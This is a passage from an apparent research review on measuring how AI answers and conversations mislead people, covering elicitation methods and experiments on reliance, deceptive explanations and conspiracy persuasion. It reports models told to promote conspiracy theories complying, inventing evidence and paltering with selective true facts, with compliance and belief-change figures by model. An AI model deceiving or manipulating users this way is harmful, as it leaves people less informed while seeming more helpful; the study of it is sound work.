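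Someone also has to score what people write. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Five language models rated how far each post supported the theory, and the median rating became its score. One of the researchers also rated 150 posts without seeing the models' ratings. The researcher's ratings correlated with the models' at 0.77 and agreed with them 87% of the time on which side a post took. But changes in the posts, weighted by how willing people were to share them, correlated only moderately with changes in belief (0.41 when the AI system argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against). Scoring people's public posts is therefore a poor substitute for asking them what they believe.

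### Comparing beliefs over time and between groups

Measuring the same people before and after a message removes much of the variation between them. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the before and after ratings correlate at 0.8. The changes then have a standard deviation of about 16, and a study that compares changes needs 40% as many participants as one that compares final ratings. If the correlation is 0.5, both studies need the same number of participants.

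The weakness of this design is that beliefs, or at least ratings, can change for other reasons. People may think harder the second time or place the slider less carefully. Selecting people by their first rating adds to the problem. Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, which left room for movement in both directions and avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics. But some of these people would have rated it outside that range on another day, and their second ratings will tend to move back towards their usual level.

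A control group that rates the claim twice, with no relevant message in between, shows how much ratings drift on their own. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier experiments to estimate this drift, but they did randomly assign whether the AI system argued for or against the theory. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the two groups valid even if ratings drift. If drift adds 2 points to everyone's second rating, true effects of +10 and −10 will appear as +12 and −8. The gap of 20 points is still correct, but promoting the theory wrongly looks more effective than debunking it. Their finding that the conversations changed beliefs therefore doesn't depend on drift being small, but their finding that the two effects were about equal does.

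Researchers can also assign people to different messages and ask for their beliefs only afterwards. Band and colleagues did this by asking people for forecasts after they had read paragraphs from different models. Such a study can show that one model's answers leave readers better calibrated than another's. It would need a group that read nothing to show whether either model's answers leave readers worse calibrated than no answer would.

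Some studies put every participant through several conditions. Soós and colleagues divided 30 students into three groups and 30 research topics into three blocks. Each group read news articles for one block, abstracts for another and social media posts for the third, so differences between students or topics could not explain the results. Zhou and colleagues had each participant play with two or more versions of the AI system, because people differ widely in how they interpret phrases such as "I believe". Testing each person in several conditions requires fewer participants, but makes it easier for them to notice what the researchers have changed.

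The first rating can influence the second. Someone who remembers choosing 50 may stay close to it to seem consistent, or may move away from it because she thinks being asked again means she should. A design named after the psychologist Richard Solomon tests for this by omitting the first rating for half the participants in each condition. If their final ratings match those of the people who were asked twice, the first rating probably had little effect on the second.

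Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this is not a meaningful problem in online experiments. They also point out that arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it but had little effect on what people said they would post, although any pressure to please the researchers should have applied to both. This argument is only partly convincing, because it is more embarrassing to say you would publicly promote a conspiracy theory than to move a slider to please a researcher. A more direct check is to tell some participants that the researchers expect belief to rise and others that the researchers expect it to fall. If the two groups respond alike, guessing the hypothesis can't explain much of the result.

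Most of these designs also measure beliefs only minutes after the message. Costello and colleagues collected all their ratings in one session, so they can't show how long a false belief would have lasted. They corrected every participant whom the AI system had tried to persuade of a theory, so they could hardly have waited a month to measure this. Invented worlds avoid this problem, because a false belief about an imaginary house does no harm if researchers leave it uncorrected for a month.

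### Paying people to report honestly

A participant who gains nothing from accuracy may answer carelessly, so economists often pay people by a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. If a reader believes a claim with probability p and reports q, her expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is lowest when q equals p. If her payment falls in proportion to her squared error, she earns the most on average by reporting the probability she believes.

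Paying people according to the squared error of their reports encourages honesty if they care only about average earnings. Suppose the payment is $10 × (1 − squared error) and a reader thinks a claim has a 0.8 probability of being true. Reporting 0.8 pays $9.60 if the claim is true and $3.60 if it is false, for an average of $8.40 given the reader's belief. Reporting 0.5 pays $7.50 either way, and a cautious person may prefer that certain amount.

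*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) introduced a rule that is meant to keep a reader's attitude to risk from affecting the belief she reports. The rule rewards accuracy with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the reader wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning is therefore one minus her expected squared error, and it is highest when she reports her true belief. Her attitude to risk should not matter because the only possible outcomes are winning and not winning.

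In practice, people often misreport under this rule too. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer chose between a red and a blue urn, and the students reported how likely it was to have chosen the red one. The researchers had told them this probability, for example 2 in 10, so any other report was false. Each student did this ten times, and the prize was $8. Each version of the experiment had about 60 students.

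All the students learned that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning. In one version they also saw exactly how their chances changed as they moved the slider, and 41.5% of their reports were false. Without those details, 21.7% were. When the correct report was not 50%, 52.8% of reports were false with the details and 20.3% without them. In these cases, 53.7% of the false reports made with the details fell between the truth and 50%, and 32.6% fell between the truth and the nearer end of the scale.

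The payments help explain this pull towards the middle. For a student who knows that red has an 80% chance, the options include these:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of the prize if red | Chance of the prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of a true belief of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and it greatly raises the chance in the worse outcome. Some students said afterwards that they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. In another version, students saw no details at first but learned their chances of winning after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of winning chances without mentioning beliefs.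 Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance, and those who missed it usually chose a pair whose two chances were too close together.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original participants' data and confirmed the bias towards the middle. Danz and colleagues found a similar problem when they paid participants directly by squared error. When the chances were uneven, false reports rose from 25.6% to 39.2% if participants were given details of the incentives.

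This bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Among participants who did not see the payment details, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. Among those who saw the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. In the drug example, the partial answer raises the reader's belief from 0.4 to 0.8 and her squared error by 0.48. If every reported belief shifts a fifth of the way toward 0.5, researchers will record 0.42 and 0.74, and the measured harm will fall to 0.37.

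Payment can improve reports of belief, but not reliably. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research centre's blog post, describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which theoretically sound payment methods did not always produce better data than simple unpaid questions. A reasonable compromise is to pay by a proper rule, tell participants truthfully that honesty gives them the best chance, and supply the figures on request. Only one of the 60 students who were not shown the figures asked for them.

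Danz and colleagues also suggest asking coarser questions, such as which outcome is most likely or whether a probability is above a cutoff that matters. Such questions are easier to reward clearly, which is an argument for accept-or-reject tasks. These tasks record less about a belief but give people less opportunity to hedge.

### Receivers who are not allowed to know anything

If a reader rejects an answer she already knows is wrong, that is little evidence of how misleading the wording is. Band and colleagues therefore told readers to ignore their own knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues instead asked people how well they knew each answer and excluded the items people knew, which removed 21 of 100 items for the original model and 22 of 100 for the trained one. Jones and colleagues chose questions that students found hard, told them not to consult outside sources, and excluded those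 who admitted doing so.

Telling people to ignore what they know is the least reliable of these methods, because people cannot forget a fact on request. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the language model they used as a listener also had trouble following this instruction, so they removed the answers from the text it judged. Excluding the items people already know avoids this problem but relies on their own judgement of what they know, so someone who is sure of a wrong answer may be excluded as knowledgeable. The remaining items are also harder than the original set.

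Each method helps isolate the effect of the message, but it describes a receiver who can't check anything. Receivers who can check may accept far fewer wrong answers. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers on topics they know nothing about. If they know enough to reject 30% of all wrong answers and accept 60% of the rest, they accept 42% overall. If they then catch half of those by looking them up, the rate falls to 21%.

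Background knowledge can make an answer more misleading, so results from people told to ignore what they know don't necessarily show the worst case. For example, only readers who assume that fewer patients would have recovered without a drug will take the statement that 8 of 10 recovered as a sign that it works. A reader who ignored everything she knew might draw no conclusion. Telling people to ignore what they know therefore suits trivia, where answers are right or wrong, better than true statements that mislead through what readers add to them. For those statements, researchers would do better to measure what people know beforehand and report results separately for people who know more and less. They could also let a randomly chosen half of participants search the web.

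### Consent, debriefing and correction

An experiment on misleading answers may have to mislead its participants. Before people agreed to take part, Costello and colleagues warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate, and did not hide that they would be talking to an AI system. Jones and colleagues told students that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. They described the AI system only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. Such warnings probably make participants more suspicious than ordinary users. If everyone receives the same warning, comparisons between groups remain fair, but the measured rate of belief in false answers may be lower than it would be among ordinary users.

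Experimenters also need to correct any false beliefs before participants leave. Jones and colleagues told students that the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong, and gave each student the questions with the correct answers. This is enough when every question has a short answer. In the study by Costello and colleagues, participants whom the AI system had tried to persuade of a theory first read a notice that it might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of a model, which had the whole earlier conversation and corrected the false claims in it. A third rating showed whether the correction had worked.

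That rating covered only the theory under discussion, although the first conversation had also increased belief in other conspiracy theories. Correcting false claims also doesn't help when the AI system has misled someone with true ones. If a participant has read only the partial answer about the drug, there is no false sentence to rebut. To correct her belief, the debriefing has to include the placebo figure that the answer left out.

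## Human experiments on single answers

Many experiments give people one AI answer, or just the beginning of one, and record whether they rely on it or how likely they think it is to be right. Only some measure reliance on wrong answers separately from reliance in general.

### How wording changes reliance

Zhou and colleagues ran three experiments with the Rel-A.I. game, in which players decide whether to rely on an AI agent's answer after seeing only the opening words. For each experiment, they recruited 50 new people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Players' scores did not affect their pay. In the experiment on subject matter, players dealt with five agents, one for each subject, and relied on them at these rates:

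| Subject | Strong wording | Moderate wording | Weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 59.8% | 12.0% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

Wording affected reliance much more than subject did. Reliance was 75 to 83 percentage points lower with weak wording ("I think it might be...") than with strong wording ("I'm certain it's..."), while the largest gap between two subjects at the same strength of wording was about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people rely more on answers about mathematics because they think of machines as good at calculation, but the evidence for a difference between subjects is modest. Wang and Hu (2026), who tried to replicate the study with language models in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance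 Measurement?*, calculated that only 8 of the 30 possible comparisons between subjects show a difference clearly distinguishable from zero, assuming that every choice was independent. All eight compare a mathematical subject with a non-mathematical one. Each subject also had its own questions, which may account for some of the difference.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study by members of the same team, found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", and never after "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". People rarely override an answer that contains no expression of confidence. Most AI answers contain none, since language models seldom state their confidence unless asked.

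A phrase's effect also depends on what else the agent says. In another Rel-A.I. experiment, players answered 30 geography questions with each of two agents. One agent mixed strong and moderate expressions of confidence, and the other mixed moderate and weak ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases 57.4% of the time when the less confident agent used them, and 52.4% when the more confident one did. Presumably "I'm pretty sure" is more convincing from an agent that never expresses greater confidence. A developer therefore can't make a system safe just by matching each phrase to a fixed probability. Players were also more willing to work again with the more confident agent (74%, compared with 39.8% for the other).

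The remaining experiment tested friendliness. Two agents gave identical replies, except that one began half of its replies with a greeting. Greetings raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points on average, and the most effective one, "I'm happy to help!", raised it by 2.9. The paper's abstract reports a 30% difference in reliance, but this compares players who came to see the greeting agent as more competent with players who did not. Perceived competence may have caused the reliance, or players who had relied on the agent may have rated it more highly afterwards.

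How people respond to a hedge may also depend on who seems unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to uncertain answers to medical questions. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, people relied less on answers hedged with a personal pronoun, such as "I'm not sure, but...", than on answers hedged impersonally.

### When reliance is a mistake

None of these rates shows that anyone was misled. Relying on 90% of confidently worded answers is sensible if nearly all of them are right, but foolish if half are wrong. The researchers did not split the Rel-A.I. results by whether the hidden answer was right, so the results can't distinguish the two cases.

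Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tried to fill this gap by combining reliance with accuracy. They had GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and express some degree of confidence in every answer. They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese) to play a version of the Rel-A.I. game, half in that language and half in English. Multiplying the reliance rate by the share of wrong answers gives what they call overreliance risk:

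| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Nobody in the game relied on a wrong answer from GPT-4o, so overreliance risk is calculated by multiplying error rates from exam questions by reliance rates from geography trivia. The calculation also assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers when both are strongly worded. This is reasonable when the answer is hidden, but less so when people can read it and may recognise a mistake.

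High reliance can be reasonable. By the same figures, someone who relied on every strongly worded English answer from GPT-4o would be right about 89 times in 100. If players gain as many points for a right answer as they lose for a wrong one, relying on every such answer is the best strategy, and the bilingual players, who relied on 66%, relied on too few. But 77% of the smallest Llama model's strongly worded German answers were wrong, so relying on 62% of them would lose far more points than it gained. Players behaved the same way in both cases because they did not know which model they were dealing with.

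Wording affected people's reliance on answers far more than the differences in accuracy justified. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording than when it hedged, and the Llama models showed no significant difference. In the Rel-A.I. experiments, reliance fell from well over 80% to below 15% as the wording weakened. People who depend this much on wording will accept confident errors from such models and reject many correct answers because they are hedged.

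Players relied more on answers with Japanese expressions of confidence than on answers with English ones, even when the expressions were weak. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were hedges, but players discounted these, so the extra caution protected players less than it would have in English. But discounting hedges may be the right way to read a language in which people hedge out of habit. To show that discounting them misleads people, researchers would need to compare how often people rely on hedged Japanese answers with how often those answers are right.

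### What readers think the model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured beliefs instead of choices. In the study, 301 people in the United States read an AI system's answers and explanations and stated the probability that each answer was right, judging 40 answers each. Some saw answers that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to exam questions, and others saw answers that a version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

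In one illustration, the model assigns its answer a 0.46 probability of being correct, while a person who reads its explanation estimates 0.95. If 0.46 is the true probability, the reader's expected squared error is 0.49. It would be 0.25 if the explanation had led the reader to estimate 0.46.

The researchers found that readers had much higher calibration error than the models themselves, for all three models. It was about 0.29 for people who judged GPT-3.5's answers. Readers were also worse at discrimination, or telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for pure guessing. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%.

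The discrimination result is stronger evidence of poor communication than the calibration result. To cover the full range of model confidence, the researchers chose an unusually large share of questions on which the models were unsure, and only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Readers who expected the models to be as reliable as usual would look overconfident on these questions, even if they judged the models well in daily life. That expectation can't explain their poor discrimination, because the discrimination measure does not depend on the share of right answers.

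Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not help them judge whether the answer was right. In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest kind gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers' discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% for long explanations and 57% for the shortest kind.

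Readers responded appropriately when an explanation expressed doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. But they selected these cases after the experiment, and the participants had also seen many mismatched explanations. The Rel-A.I. finding about moderate phrases suggests that people might interpret the same words differently if they used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

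Even then, better judgements of the model did not lead to better answers. In the exam experiments, people chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can find a better one or put off the decision.

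### Explanations of wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how people's beliefs change when an AI system argues for something false. They recruited 1,192 people in the United States, who each rated either 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read the system's feedback, and could then revise their ratings. About half the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. The feedback was deliberately wrong about half the time.

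A wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. These figures probably overstate the harm relative to no feedback, because the regression appears to compare wrong feedback with correct feedback.

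Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed beliefs more than correct ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They take this to mean that deception is more persuasive than honesty, but the limits of the rating scale could be a simpler reason for the difference. Someone who first rates a false headline 2 can lower the rating by only one point after a correct explanation, but can raise it by three after a wrong one. If people's first ratings are better than chance, wrong explanations will usually have more room to change them.

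Wrong explanations were less convincing when they were logically invalid, at least for false headlines, where belief was 0.35 points lower. The researchers called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without making the label true. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The system's explanation for calling it true described a nationwide bus tour, which would not make the headline true even if the tour were real. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the published version of the study, suggests that teaching people to reason better could help protect them.

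The evidence does not fully support that suggestion. Each headline had only one wrong explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines and may have differed in other ways. For true headlines, belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower after an invalid argument that the headline was false than after a valid one. It should have been higher if the suggestion were right, though the difference was not statistically significant. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected from wrong explanations, and people who said they knew more about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more after a wrong explanation.

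The study's answer key is also wrong for at least one of its printed trivia items, "The black box in a plane is black", which it marks as true. The explanation that the study classes as deceptive correctly says that the box is bright orange. A participant persuaded by this explanation would have become better informed, but the study would have counted the change as harm. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

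Medical studies show a similar pattern with more practical questions. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students, who received correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this and other research, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients from the US medical licensing exam. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, and the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

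Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations harm more than correct ones help. But a real benefit might not be statistically significant in a trial of this size. If the students were split into three equal groups of 37, and scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, two groups would have to differ by at least about 7 points for the difference to be significant.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* appears to describe the same study, in which participants looked at images of skin disease alongside an AI prediction.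 *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* similarly found that wrong advice about middle-ear infections lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

If the Columbia figures are percentage points, explanations help laypeople on average when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, because 0.62 × 13 roughly equals 0.38 × 21. At 90% accuracy, the average gain would be 9.6 points. A study in which half the answers are wrong can therefore show how much a wrong answer harms people, but not whether they are worse off for using the system. This calculation is rough, because people may trust a system less when it is often wrong, in which case each error by a usually reliable system could do more harm than these experiments suggest.

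### Whether people check

Most of these experiments did not let people look anything up before judging an answer, but Kim and colleagues' medical study did. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people in that study with access to AI answers checked other sources less than people without it. Searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with AI answers still did worse overall than those who had none. Kim and colleagues had to rely on participants' own reports of whether they had searched.

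Yazan and colleagues instead tracked the websites people visited, using a browser extension. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a web search button. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could use any other source, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

Many participants seemed to have a fixed habit of either checking or not checking. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Search can correct errors only if people use it when they need it, and these participants apparently could not tell when they needed it.

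The chatbot's errors still had a large effect on people's final answers. With other factors held constant, the odds that a person answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Visiting more non-AI websites did not predict greater accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out in the combined results, so trust seemed to make no difference. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot showed the opposite pattern, because their scepticism made them more likely to reject its answer whether it was right or wrong.

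Yazan and colleagues recommend checking answers with a second AI tool, because people who consulted more of these tools were more accurate. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, since individual participants were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more AI tools than usual. People who are better at finding answers may simply use more AI tools.

The researchers also gave half the participants a chatbot with a warm, enthusiastic style, and concluded that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers. The estimated effect of warmth on agreement was nearly the same for right answers (0.66 on the log-odds scale) as for wrong ones (0.72), though only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant. Warmth seems more likely to increase agreement in general than to increase it specifically for wrong answers.

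The choice of questions probably made search less useful than it normally is. The researchers wrote questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers marked 2009, for France, as correct, but they acknowledge that Estonia has a claim to have done so in 2000, which was the chatbot's "wrong" answer. Someone who checked that answer and accepted it therefore had some evidence for it.

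Every participant could search, so the study shows that people still rely on wrong answers when they can check them, but not how much more they would do so if they couldn't.

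## Human experiments on conversations

In a conversation, an AI system can answer a person's objections and build on its earlier replies, but the person also gets more chances to notice a mistake. In most conversation experiments, researchers tell the model which conclusion to argue for, so the results show how far a model can mislead people when someone wants it to. A few have tested assistants that nobody told to mislead.

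### Promoting conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. People sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation took between five and ten minutes.

In the second experiment, 814 people talked to GPT-4o with OpenAI's usual safeguards. The researchers' instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, and the safeguards did little to stop it. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, the same rate as the version without safeguards in the first experiment. Belief rose by 11.9 points on the 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft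 to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence. A second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that debunk conspiracy theories, had the control group that these experiments lacked. Its conversations lowered belief by about 8 to 12 points more than the control condition did, depending on how seriously people had considered that they might be wrong. Drift in the ratings therefore probably explains little of the fall in belief that Costello and colleagues found. This evidence is only indirect for the conversations that promoted a theory.

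In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Promoting a theory more often produced a small rise in belief, while debunking led a minority to give up most of their belief.

In the first experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. Judging the models by user ratings would therefore have favored the one that left people less well informed.

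### Arguing with accurate claims only

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and 818 people took part. This greatly weakened the model's arguments for conspiracy theories, but had little effect on its arguments against them:

| GPT-4o version | Rise in belief, arguing for | False claims, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing against |
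|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 13.6 | 26.5% | 12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 22.8% | 12.9 | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | 4.55 | 5.9% | 11.0 | 4.0% |

Refusals explain part of the drop. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was told to promote a theory accurately, it did not try to. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to list accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.55 points, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85.2%. GPT-4o was therefore about two-thirds as persuasive when it did argue for a theory under this instruction as when it was free to lie.

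Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to refusals, but by this arithmetic refusals account for a little under half of it. This estimate is rough, because the model may have refused mainly when a theory had little true evidence for it, and such theories would have been harder to promote anyway.

In the quarter of each experiment's conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The standard model's most accurate conversations were thus about as persuasive as the rest of its conversations.

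Costello and colleagues describe this as a difference between local truth, whether each claim is true, and global truth, whether the conclusion the claims support is true. A model could truthfully say that some aircraft trails last for hours and that governments have experimented with changing the weather. Someone who hears both may conclude that the trails are part of such an experiment, although the model never said so. This is paltering, and the researchers think GPT-4o did it by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context.

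The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, which weakens the accurate conversations as evidence of paltering. The most accurate conversations may have been about the theories with the most truth in them. The fact-check rated about 7% of the theories neither true nor false, and believing one of those more strongly may not have been a mistake.

### What the fact-checks leave uncertain

Costello and colleagues used a chain of language models to check the claims. One model split each reply into claims, leaving out opinions and advice. Others picked the claims that were concrete enough to check and supported the model's side. A model with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

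Each conversation in the third experiment contained about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory, so a false rate of 5.9% means about 0.7 false claims per conversation. If these were spread randomly, about half the conversations would have contained at least one. A single invented document could persuade someone more than eleven true but minor facts would, so the results don't prove that true claims alone caused the rise.

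The checking process also left out inferences and vague generalities, because they are hard to confirm or refute with a search engine. But a paltering argument may depend on those sentences. "It makes you wonder why they kept it secret" makes no checkable claim, but it suggests a conclusion to the reader. The false-claim rate therefore covers the sentences where paltering is least likely to show. A cleaner test would use fixed texts in which human fact-checkers had confirmed every sentence, and would also show some participants the missing context.

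### Corrections and newer models

The correction after the second experiment reduced belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started. The first experiment's correction had a similar effect. The written warning that participants read first may have caused part of the drop. In the fourth experiment, people whose model had argued against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower afterwards. This suggests that the corrections did more than push people back towards their starting belief. The corrections came within minutes, though, and few people outside an experiment would get one.

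The fourth experiment compared four models that were among the most capable available when it ran. All had their usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told them to promote a theory:

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
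| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of its conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions. Among the three models that complied, a fact-checker would rank Claude as the least misleading by a wide margin, yet belief rose most in its conversations. The differences in belief among the three are uncertain because their margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that the models with more false claims raised belief more.

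The effect on what people would say in public was smaller. Talking to Claude or Grok raised the share of people who would post in favour of their theory by less than 9 percentage points, and neither rise was statistically significant. Across the four models, debunking lowered that share by 23.9 points.

### Advisers that are always wrong

People usually consult the same AI system many times, which might teach them when not to believe it. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, with questions that have a right answer. One asked about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When was the jar half full? (The answer is day 9.)

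In the first three experiments, students answered 30 such questions with two options each and then discussed five of them with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or, for some students in the third experiment, a one-line hint. The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, and others did not. These are the shares who adopted GPT-4.5's answer in the fifth conversation:

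| Experiment | Average initial confidence | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Students learned to discount a bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment is not statistically significant, so it does not show that a bad record made the adviser more persuasive.

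In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the student had answered correctly with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Of the students whose adviser had been helpful until then, 67% gave up their correct answer and followed the adviser, whom they had learned from feedback to trust. The researchers estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

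Some students in this experiment saw only the hint, a line stating which answer was correct. Hints persuaded 17% of students overall, while conversations persuaded 42%. The difference shows how much more persuasive the model was when it argued for an answer than when it only stated one, which could not be measured by counting false statements.

The first experiment also shows why it helps to record confidence. In its fifth conversation, the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. Students' accuracy fell only slightly, from 51% to 47%, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. The researchers assumed that 0% confidence means a coin toss, so these confidence levels correspond to probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.88. If every student had held the average confidence, the mean squared error would have risen from 0.26 to 0.42, and a study that counted only right answers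 would have missed most of this increase.

In the second experiment, students with the always-wrong adviser rated it as wrong more often than students with the always-right adviser did, but they followed it just as much. Correct knowledge helped people more. Across all four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as a true one. When people were 90% confident, models were about 17 percentage points more successful when they argued for the truth. This protection is limited, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

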